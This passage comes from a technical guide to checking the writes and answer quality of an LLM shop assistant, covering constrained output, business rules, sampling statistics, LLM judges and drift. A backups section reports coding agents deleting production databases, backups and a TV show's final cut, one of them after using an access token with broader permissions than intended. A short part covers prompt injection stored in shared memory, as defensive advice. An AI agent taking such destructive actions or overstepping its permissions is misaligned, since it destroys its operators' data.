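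Here p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, and q(t) is its probability after the constraint. Suppose a refund field may contain only "approved" or "denied". If the model assigns 60% probability to starting an explanation, 30% to "approved" and 10% to "denied", the constraint changes these to 0%, 75% and 25%.

The result has the right format, but the model must still fill every required field. If the schema requires an order number and the customer never mentioned one, the model has to make one up. The shop should therefore allow "unknown" in the schema and send such cases back to the customer. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of another side effect. A model is about to write "89,000", but the constraint forbids the comma, so the model writes 890000, ten times the intended number.

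*JSONSchemaBench* also tested constraints on thousands of real schemas, using a very small Llama model. Without constraints, the model's output was valid for 90% of schemas for function calls but only 13% of a set of difficult schemas from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The best constraint tool, Guidance, raised these figures to 96% and 41%. Most of the remaining failures on the difficult set involved schemas that Guidance could not process. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of the difficult schemas, but its output was valid for all of those. Another tool, XGrammar, accepted more schemas but let through invalid output in tests of 38 of 45 schema features. These results are nearly two years old, but keeping the schema simple and validating the finished output with ordinary code are still sensible precautions.

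Constraints don't have to slow the application down. On the function-call schemas, Guidance took about 6 milliseconds per token, versus 15 for the unconstrained model, because it could skip ahead wherever the schema left only one possibility. A third tool, Outlines, took more than three seconds to prepare a typical schema, which would be far too slow for a live chat unless the shop prepared its schemas in advance.

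### Valid format, false value

Recent models rarely get the format wrong, even without enforcement. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts into JSON. On 5,000 text records, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 complied with the schema 99.97% of the time, which at the shop would mean about six format failures a day. However, only 82.5% of its values were exactly right, and fewer than half of its responses were right in every field. The best model for value accuracy got 83.0% right. In one meeting transcript, the speakers discussed a market aged 15 to 35, but a model recorded "25 to 35".

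The scoring was strict, and a model that wrote "United States" where the answer key had "American" got no credit, so 17% overestimates the rate of harmful errors. The models also ran with reasoning switched off or at its minimum, and newer ones have come out since. Singh and colleagues work for a company that sells AI tools, and one of the models tested appears to be their own, although it came only sixth. Even so, the gap between format and content is so wide that the shop's invented split, with 60 format faults for every 40 false values, probably makes format checks look more useful than they are.

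Enforcing the schema had little effect on whether the values were correct. When Singh and colleagues turned on constrained generation for three models, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. They tested this only on 115 meeting transcripts, the hardest material in the benchmark.

Before Ontario approved 20 commercial AI note-taking systems for doctors, evaluators compared the systems' notes on the same two simulated consultations. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 12 of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine made up information. The purchasing process gave accuracy only 4% of the points and set no minimum score for it. These tests predate April 2025, and two recordings can't establish an error rate, but a wrong drug name is an error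 that a format check would miss.

#### Business rules

A business rule compares a proposed write with what the company already knows. A refund can't exceed the amount paid, and an order that the courier has delivered can't go back to "packing". *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) gives an example that shows the limits of such rules. A model processes an invoice for $1,530.00 dated February 12, 2024, and extracts the date as February 31 and the amount as 1530.50. A calendar rule catches the date, but no general rule catches the amount because 1530.50 is an ordinary price, so it has to be checked against the invoice.

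Keeping the model from producing the value at all is safer still. The shop's code can take the customer number from the login and let the customer pick the order from a list. For a new address, it can check that the model's proposed text appears in the customer's message, then ask the customer, who is best placed to spot a mistake, to confirm it. Similarly, TNW's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that a watchdog wants patients in Britain's health service to receive their AI-written notes to check.

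#### Holding doubtful writes

For values that no rule can settle, the application can hold the write until a person approves it. Goh and Mueller's system, CONSTRUCT, chooses which ones to hold. It sends the source document and the extracted data to a language model in five parallel calls with different instructions, some asking for a score for each field and others for the whole output. It then combines the field scores s₁ to sₙ with a harmonic mean:

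H = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

In the invoice example, the final field scores are 0.99 for the vendor, 0.03 for the date, 0.16 for the amount and 0.98 for the currency. Their ordinary average is 0.54, which looks tolerable, but their harmonic mean is about 0.10. The harmonic mean suits the purpose because the lowest scores dominate it, and one bad field is enough to make a record wrong.

Goh and Mueller, who work for Cleanlab, the company behind CONSTRUCT, describe customers who review 1% to 5% of cases by hand. At that rate, the shop would hold 200 to 1,000 writes a day for review, which would take 10 to 50 hours at three minutes each. Even if all 40 false values were among them, only 4% to 20% of the held writes would be wrong. The shop could reduce the work by holding only doubtful refunds and address changes.

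A held write should stay in a separate table that the warehouse and the search index can't read. The approval screen also needs careful design, because in the London case the reviewer had found the error and the software still let the uncorrected version into the record.

### Documents that a model edits many times

When a model changes the address on an order, it replaces one field and leaves the rest unchanged. An unchecked response poses a greater risk to stored data when the model rewrites a whole document, such as a help page or a running summary of a customer's history.

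*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this damage with pairs of edits in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into files by type of expense and then merges them back into date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage. The test used real documents from 52 fields of work and ran ten pairs in a row, for 20 edits.

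The three best of the 19 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost about 25% of the content on average. About 80% of the total loss came from sudden drops, in which a single pair of edits lowered the score by at least ten percentage points. After other pairs, the documents came back almost intact. A person who checked a few early edits could easily conclude that the model was reliable. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20 they had fallen to 48% and 64%.

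Short documents survived much better than long ones. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those with 10,000. Seventeen of the 19 models did almost no damage to Python code. Giving four of the models tools for editing files and running code made the results slightly worse, although Laban and colleagues used only a basic set-up.

Nobody reviewed the documents between edits, so the experiment shows what happens without checks. OpenAI's models also improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and current models probably do better. The shop can still avoid most of the problem. Its code can compare the old and new versions of a help page and reject changes outside the requested edit. It can also rebuild a customer summary from the original conversations each time instead of summarising the last summary.

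### Personal data and injected instructions

Customers type details into a chat that the shop doesn't want to keep, such as a card number or a medical reason for a return. If the assistant copies these into a ticket note, it may later retrieve the note while helping someone else. Redacting the details before saving the note is much easier than removing them afterwards, when they may also be in the search index, the assistant's memory, the logs and the backups. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* stresses that each of these places needs its own protection.

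Storage also makes prompt injection more dangerous, because an instruction saved in a shared document or memory can affect conversations beyond the original one. It enters every later request that retrieves it, and those requests may run with another user's permissions. A guardrail that checks the text only when the assistant saves it has one chance to detect the attack, so the shop should check stored text again whenever the application retrieves it.

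The survey recommends separate memories for different users and labels that show where each piece of text came from. The model may still follow an instruction in labeled text, but ordinary code can check the label. For example, the shop could block refunds in any request that includes retrieved text written by another customer. The survey classifies published attacks but doesn't count incidents, so it doesn't show how often stored instructions cause harm in practice.

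### Keeping a record of origin

To reverse a write, the shop needs to know the old value, so each write should add an entry to a log that the assistant can't edit. Besides what the application already logs for each request, the entry should contain the old and new values, the conversation that led to the write and the version of the prompt.

Suppose the team discovers that one version of the prompt caused the assistant to confuse billing and delivery addresses for three days. The team can search the log for every address change made under that version. For each one, a program checks whether the order still contains the address the assistant wrote. If the address has changed since, the program should leave it alone. If it hasn't, restoring the old address may not be enough, because the customer did ask for a change. The program has to find the right address in the conversation or ask the customer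 again.

After correcting a stored record, the team also has to correct its copies, such as search entries and memory notes. Each copy can carry the identifier of the original record, so that correcting the record triggers a rebuild of the copy. A rebuild can't reverse shipped parcels or paid refunds, so someone has to phone about those.

Deletions are easier to reverse if the application first hides a record and erases it only after, say, 30 days. The old values in the log may include personal data that the shop has promised to delete, so the log needs a time limit and a way to erase individual entries.

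### Could later evaluation and backups replace inline checks?

Some teams might prefer to let every write through, score a sample afterwards and restore a backup if something goes wrong. This would avoid delays and false alarms, and recent incidents lend it some support.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single command also removed the backups stored with the database, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. According to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, the company used a three-month-old copy until its cloud provider restored the data from backups kept elsewhere. These details come mainly from the founder, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our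 production database”* cautions that some of them rely on the chatbot's own account.

Other companies were less fortunate. Antipov (2026) describes in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* how, in July, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one. Backups recovered only part of the data. In October, Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the show could not air, which suggests that no usable copy was left.

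These are anecdotes, and they mostly involve agents with broad access to servers rather than support assistants. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage by AI agents with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells data security, and the count gives no failure rate because it lacks the number of agents in use. Press reports also favour spectacular deletions and rarely cover errors such as a false value in one order, which the company itself may never discover.

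Backups are much less useful against such scattered errors. Without inline checks, the shop would store 280,000 writes in two weeks, 1,400 of them wrong. Restoring a two-week-old backup would remove those errors along with 278,600 correct writes. A newer backup would keep more of the correct writes but also more of the errors.

Sampling would not find most of the bad records either. A 1% sample would contain about one of each day's 100 bad writes, or 14 of the 1,400 after two weeks. This could be enough to alert the team if the scorers recognise the errors. Laban and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, used as an LLM judge, captured at most a quarter of the variation in how badly documents were damaged. A nightly scan of every record could find the 60 a day that break the schema, but it would miss the 40 that contain false values.

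Later checks are good enough when the team can correct a write before anyone relies on it. If the assistant puts a ticket in the wrong category, the error does little harm if it is corrected that night, but an address on a parcel that leaves this evening needs an inline check. Inline checks can't replace backups, because they cover only the routes that the developers anticipated. The PocketOS agent, for example, had found an access token with wider permissions than the company realised, and used it. The shop's assistant should have credentials that can't delete the order database, and it should have no access to the backups.

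## How does a sample of traffic become an estimate of quality?

Suppose that 4% of the shop's responses break its written quality standard, which covers wrong facts, ignored questions and broken policies. This figure and the shop's other figures below are invented. The team doesn't know the true rate and has to estimate it from one day's sample of 1,000 responses. An LLM judge scores all of them, and people score 200 of them, which takes ten hours at three minutes each.

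### Preparing the logged responses

A reply such as "Yes, you can return it until Friday" may be right or wrong, depending on the delivery date and the returns policy. The sampling program must therefore collect the earlier messages, retrieved pages and tool results along with the reply.

Before anyone scores these items, another program replaces names, addresses and card numbers with placeholders. Using the same placeholder everywhere would hide some faults. For example, if the correct address and the wrong one the assistant stored both read "removed", the scorer can't see that they differ. Labels such as "address A" and "address B" keep the difference visible.

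The sample, like the logs, needs restricted access and a deletion date. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes both precautions at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. Pinterest's system estimates what share of views goes to posts that break the site's rules. It doesn't score LLM responses, but it has to solve the same sampling problems and has run daily for over a year.

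### Choosing the sample

In uniform sampling, every response has the same chance of selection, here 1%. The share of bad responses in the sample is then right on average. If the scoring were perfect, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of bad responses and n the number sampled. For 4% and 1,000 responses, this gives about 1.2 percentage points either way. The resulting range, 2.8% to 5.2%, is a 95% confidence interval, meaning that the method produces a range containing the true rate in about 95 of 100 samples. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the traffic.

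A uniform sample gives the team little information about small slices of traffic. If 2% of the shop's traffic is in Portuguese, the sample contains only about 20 Portuguese responses. The team could instead draw 200 at random from the 2,000 Portuguese responses and 800 from the other 98,000. Suppose 20 of the 200 and 32 of the 800 are bad, or 10% and 4%. Pooling the two groups would give 5.2% overall, which is too high because Portuguese makes up a fifth of this sample. Weighting each rate by its share of the traffic gives 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 4% = 4.1%.

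The same idea works for any sample in which the team knows each response's chance of selection, π:

estimated bad rate = (sum of 1/π over the bad responses sampled) / (sum of 1/π over all responses sampled)

Each Portuguese response had a chance of one in ten, so it counts as ten responses, while each of the others counts as 122.5.

With these weights, the team can also oversample responses that customers disliked or a guardrail flagged. Pinterest is more likely to sample a post if a separate model rates it as risky. According to Dobi and colleagues, samples of the same size then contained six to 11 times as many violations, depending on the policy. The risk score affects only which posts the system examines, and the weights remove the bias this introduces.

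Every response still needs some chance of selection, since no weight can make up for a group that the team never samples. If the shop scored only disliked responses, it would never learn about wrong answers that customers believed. Extreme oversampling can also make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate oversampling narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but a far more aggressive version produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as the moderate version's. When oversampling is extreme, a few items with a tiny chance of selection carry very large weights, so the estimate jumps whenever one of them is sampled.

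### Scoring with an LLM judge

The judge receives the quality standard, one prepared item and a request for a yes-or-no verdict with a short reason. It can also receive reference material, such as the current returns policy, so that it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. Pinterest stores the versions of the judge's model, prompt and policy with every label, because changing any of them can change the estimate even if the traffic stays the same.

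A judge's sensitivity is the share of bad responses that it flags, or one minus the miss rate. Its specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes, or one minus the false positive rate. If the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, it flags 32 of the 40 bad responses in the sample and 48 of the 960 acceptable ones. From those 80 flags, the team might report that 8% of responses are bad, which is twice the true rate.

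### Correcting the judge's errors

The flagged rate combines correct flags with false ones:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

At the shop, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04, or 4%.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The paper treats a correct response as the positive case, so what it calls sensitivity is specificity here, and vice versa.

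When bad responses are rare, the estimated true rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the same 8% of flags would give an estimate of 1.4% instead of 4%. Lowering sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 would only raise the estimate to 4.6%. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their judge mainly to avoid false positives. They apply the correction only when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias is large enough to look like a real trend. The shop's judge has a false positive rate of 5% and a flagged rate of 8%, well above that one-tenth threshold, so the shop needs the correction.

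The team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, and this adds uncertainty. Of 200 randomly chosen responses, about eight will be bad and 192 acceptable, so the estimate of sensitivity rests on eight examples. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which in the shop's terms is

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

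Here f is the flagged rate among the n responses that only the judge scored, t is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of bad and acceptable responses with human labels. With n = 800, m₀ = 192 and m₁ = 8, the 95% margin is about 4.9 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 8.9%. If the team treated the judge's error rates as exact, it would report a margin of 2.5 points, which is far too narrow. About two thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. For the final interval, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each set of labels, which makes the interval more reliable when the counts are small.

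The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of only 2.7 points, so for this judge the corrected estimate is worse than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out that the correction improves most on human labels alone when the judge is accurate and the true rate is near 50%, far from the shop's 4%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval.

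### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many judge scores. It takes the human result as its starting point and uses the judge to check whether the labelled responses were typical:

estimate = human bad rate + λ × (judge's flagged rate on unlabelled responses − judge's flagged rate on labelled responses)

Suppose people find ten bad responses among their 200, or 5%. The judge flags 20 of the same 200, or 10%, but only 60 of the other 800, or 7.5%. The labelled responses were probably a little worse than the rest by chance, so the estimate should be below 5%. The original version of the method sets the weight λ to 1, which subtracts the full difference between the judge's two rates and gives 5% − 2.5% = 2.5%. This correction is too large, because most of this judge's flags are false.

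A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the variance as small as possible. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the best value for yes-or-no scores:

λ = (n / (n + m)) × t(Se − f) / (f(1 − f))

where m is the number of human labels. At the shop, this is about 0.31, and the estimate becomes 5% − 0.31 × 2.5% = 4.2%. Chen and colleagues also proved that, in large samples, even the original version has a smaller variance than the correction formula. In practice the team has to estimate λ from its own labels, which can be unreliable if it has only a few.

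Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

N is the number of responses in the sample, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. The shop's judge has a ρ² of 0.29, so 200 human labels combined with its scores are worth about 261 human labels alone. Having the judge score all 100,000 responses would raise this only to 283, whereas improving the judge's specificity to 0.99 would raise it to 385 with no extra scoring. The shop should therefore improve the judge before paying for more scores. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

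He also recommends having people label at least 30 randomly chosen responses from each version under comparison. The team should adjust the judge's prompt using other examples. Otherwise the judge will do unusually well on the labelled responses, and the team will underestimate its errors on the rest.

### Which responses should people label?

The team could have people label a larger share of the flagged responses than of the rest. Suppose they label all 80 flagged responses and 120 of the other 920, and find 32 bad ones in the first group and one in the second. Each labeled response in the second group represents 920/120, or about 7.7, responses, so the estimate is 32 + 7.7 = 39.7 bad responses in 1,000, or 4.0%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 33 in 200, or 16.5%.

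| Use of the day's scores | Typical estimate | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags on all 1,000, uncorrected | 8% | 1.7 |
| 200 random human labels alone | 4% | 2.7 |
| Correction formula | 4% | 4.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 4% | 3.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 4% | 2.4 |
| All 80 flagged responses and 120 others, weighted | 4% | 1.9 |

The uncorrected flags have the narrowest margin, but their interval, 6.3% to 9.7%, doesn't contain the true rate. The method in the last row has the narrowest margin of the unbiased methods, but its estimate depends on very few missed faults. Finding two missed faults instead of one among the 120 would raise the estimate to 4.7%, so the margin is only a rough guide to the uncertainty on a single day. A week of such samples would give a much steadier estimate.

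Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared these kinds of design on three collections of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. Their simplest method sorts responses into bands by judge score, labels the same proportion of each band and weights the results by band size. With ten bands, adding the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the bands already captured most of the useful information in the scores. Labelling a larger share of some bands sometimes reduced the error more, but could increase it when the judge was confident about responses on which human verdicts varied. They recommend starting with equal proportions, which for the shop's yes-or-no judge gives the same 2.4-point margin as prediction-powered inference with the best λ.

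A team that knows where its judge is weak can send more of the responses in those areas to people. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports that this saves the most human work when the judge predicts human ratings well for some groups of items and badly for others. The shop might need many human labels for Portuguese responses and few for English ones.

*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) evaluates a product and shows how much sampling weights can change the estimate. Experts labelled answers to 22 of 179 questions and found a gain of 24.9 percentage points in what the answers covered. But these 22 included too many questions on which the judge's scores showed a large gain. Prediction-powered inference with sampling weights reduced the estimate to 15.5 points, compared with 10.0 from the judge alone. The interval around the 15.5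 ran from −1.9 to 33.0, so with so few expert labels it was uncertain whether there was any gain.

### Reusing old labels

Labelling 200 responses every day is expensive, so a team may want to reuse last month's labels. The team can't do this with prediction-powered inference if quality has changed, because the method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled responses come from the same traffic. The correction formula works with old labels as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which Lee and colleagues consider its main advantage.

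Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the assumption can fail when a different model writes the answers. He measured judges by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a useless judge and one for a perfect one. When judging answers from two models, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 and 0.67 on math questions, but 0.18 and 0.53 on biology questions. In one comparison, sharing labels between the two models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. If the shop changes the model behind its assistant, it should collect new labels before trusting the old correction.

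### When the sample contains no failures

Some faults, such as showing one customer another's address, are so serious that the team hopes to find none. Even if a sample contains none, the true rate may be above zero. If the true rate were r, a random sample of n responses would contain no failures with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. If 3,000 random responses, or three days of the shop's samples, contain no failures, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%.

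At the shop, a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 100 failed responses a day. The upper limit on the failure rate is much looser for a small part of the traffic. Three days of uniform sampling yield about 60 Portuguese responses, and finding no failures among them shows only that the failure rate for Portuguese responses is below 5%.

The rule assumes that whoever scores the sample recognises every failure. If the judge misses a fifth of failures, and people review everything it flags and find no real failure, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. The team also can't count responses toward the sample if it chose them because customers disliked them.

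### How well judges agree with experts

Simple agreement can be as misleading for judges as overall accuracy is for guardrails. The shop's judge agrees with people on 94.4% of responses, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 96%. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) describes a real case in which the median expert gave full marks for fluency to 86% of 1,600 summaries, so a judge that always gave full marks would have matched the experts that often. Gemma 3 matched them on only 13% and Qwen 3.5 on 25%, mostly because they marked more strictly. Their unrounded scores still contained some useful information, because they ranked the summaries somewhat as the experts did (rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30).

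Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is zero for chance and one for perfect agreement. The shop's judge would score 0.51.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. Where studies had checked judges against experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but reliability differed substantially between tasks. Reliability can also differ within a task. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75. When the three judges voted, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the safety criterion. The shop should therefore check its judge separately on facts, policy and tone.

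Experts also disagree with each other. In the Redpine Science evaluation, the average kappa was 0.59 between one judge and an expert, but only 0.48 between two experts. The evaluators acknowledge that this doesn't make the judge better than the experts. They declined to call either of their judges adequate because agreement between the experts fell below a level set in advance. If the shop's reviewers can't agree on what counts as a bad reply, the team needs to clarify the standard before looking for a better judge.

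*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons of general chatbot answers. Personal taste probably explains part of the disagreement, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the model would spot a wrong return date.

The most worrying result for production use comes from *Beyond Consensus* (2025), which tested judges on programming feedback for 366 incorrect high-school programs. The judges recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. A judge with a specificity of 0.96 and a sensitivity of 0.25 would flag 4.8% of the shop's responses. That is close to the true rate of 4%, but only about one flag in five would be right. If the true rate doubled to 8%, the flagged rate would rise only to 5.7%. The judges in that test are now more than a year old, but a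 modest set of known bad responses is enough to check a new one for the same weakness.

### Biases in judges

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) collects earlier studies that found judges tend to prefer answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own outputs. Position matters only when a judge compares two answers, such as one from an old prompt and one from a new prompt. Length and self-preference can also affect scores for single responses.

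Stronger judges do better but still have these biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges by swapping the order of two answers. The weakest changed its verdict in 32% of cases, and a group of stronger ones did so in 12% to 15%. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases and found severe problems in most judges, including strong but now older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A team can reduce position bias by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results.

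Taking a vote among several judges has limited benefit. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the estimated correlation between the errors of judges voting together was 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another, so they were often wrong about the same items. In the psychosis study, the vote had a kappa of 0.74, slightly below the best single judge's.

Judge scores need correcting for bias even when they agree closely with human scores. In an example constructed by Arawjo, a student tests a prompt for plainer, shorter writing. The judge's agreement with human scores is 0.83, but it favours long answers and rates the new version almost the same as the old one, 0.08 points lower out of 25. After prediction-powered inference with 15 human labels per version, the new version is ahead by 1.43 points. In Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no scores, uncorrected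 judges with a kappa of 0.81 led to false findings about 37% of the time, when the statistical test should have allowed 5%. With a large number of judge scores, even a small bias can appear statistically significant.

### What teams do in practice

Many teams rely more on people than on LLM judges. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, then focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. They recruited through their professional networks, events and a course linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and social media. Of the 31 people who answered the question about evaluation, 74% used human checking, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. With so few answers, the true share using human checking could be anywhere from 57% to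 86%, even if the sample had been random.

All the interviewed teams that used LLM judges also had people review responses. The judge rated its confidence in each response, experts reviewed those with low confidence, and the team also checked a random share of the rest. This oversamples low-confidence responses, so simply counting the faults experts find will make the system look worse than it is. A team that records each response's chance of being selected can correct for this and use the same reviews to estimate overall quality.

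These percentages don't separate evaluating live traffic from testing before release. LangChain asked about live traffic in its survey, so its figure is still the most direct one available.

A team may have an estimate of quality and still be unable to act on it. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. They recruited researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and marketing staff from start-ups and large companies through professional networks, social media and conferences. Most of the practitioners built products on other companies' models. Many evaluated by informal "vibe checks", which van der Maden and colleagues regard as a reasonable adaptation to unpredictable models and not simply as bad practice.

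They coined the term "results-actionability gap" for cases where a team has evaluation data but can't tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model caused the failures. Nineteen interviews can't show how common this is, but it could easily happen at the shop, where a developer who knows only that 4% of responses are bad doesn't know what to change. The people who label responses could also record the likely cause of each bad one, such as an outdated help page, a failed search or a reply that contradicts the page. This would take little extra time, since only 33 of the day's 200 labeled responses in the oversampled design are bad.

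## How can quality fall for weeks without anyone noticing?

An application can appear to run normally while its answers get worse. Such silent failures are hard to spot, even for the people who read the answers. If the online shop's assistant starts to get an extra one in 50 replies wrong, no customer can tell, because some replies were already wrong before the change. A team can detect the change only by comparing failure rates over time, which requires earlier estimates as well as today's.

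### Causes of decline

The provider may have changed the model or the servers that run it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses "version drift" for changes in how the provider delivers the same model, and "product drift" for cases where the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. Either way, the application keeps using the same name, and nothing in the response reveals the change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software libraries, which a team tests and adopts version by version. It proposes "compatibility gates", automatic tests that block a model update until it meets the application's standards, though these only help when the team can refuse the update.

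The team's own edits can also lower quality, as when a prompt change fixes one output rule and breaks another. Answers can also become wrong without any edit, because documents go out of date. If the shop shortens its return period but leaves an old help page unchanged, the assistant will keep quoting the old period, and an LLM judge that checks replies against the same page will pass them. *The Six-Month Cliff* (tianpan.co, 2026), a blog post, suggests treating prices as out of date after days, policies after months and stable technical material after a year. These limits are one practitioner's rules of thumb, but checking a page's date takes almost no effort.

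The mix of customer requests may also change. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10% of the shop's Portuguese replies and 4% of the others are bad. If Portuguese grows from 2% to 20% of traffic, the overall rate of bad replies rises from 4.1% to 5.2%, even though the rate within each group stays the same. To separate this effect from a real decline, the team can weight each new sample to match last month's mix of languages.

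### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that serve its Claude models. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 to load balancing (how requests are spread across servers) made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users had far more trouble than others. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

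Two more bugs appeared around August 25. A faulty configuration on one type of chip occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The other bug, in a compiler (the software that translates code into instructions for a chip), sometimes excluded the most probable next token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the compiler bug until engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

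Anthropic was running benchmarks and safety evaluations and tracking performance metrics at the time. Its engineers also did spot checks and used canary releases, which apply a change to a small share of traffic first. The company says its evaluations were too noisy and didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation.

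Users began reporting worse answers in early August. Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual ups and downs in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. The detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and the team learning of it, was about three weeks or more for the routing error. When complaints spiked on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Some scepticism about complaints was reasonable, because claims that models have declined often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. In this case, though, Claude Opus 4.1 did get worse for 56.5 hours.

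Privacy rules slowed the investigation. They limit how and when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine the failures they needed to reproduce the bugs. A smaller company would have the same problem if it deleted its logs or restricted access to them, which is another reason for the shop to keep a redacted sample that its engineers may read.

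Anthropic fixed the routing logic on September 4 and rolled back the other faulty changes between September 2 and 12. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

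### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Half a year later, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Period | Why the checks before release did not stop it |
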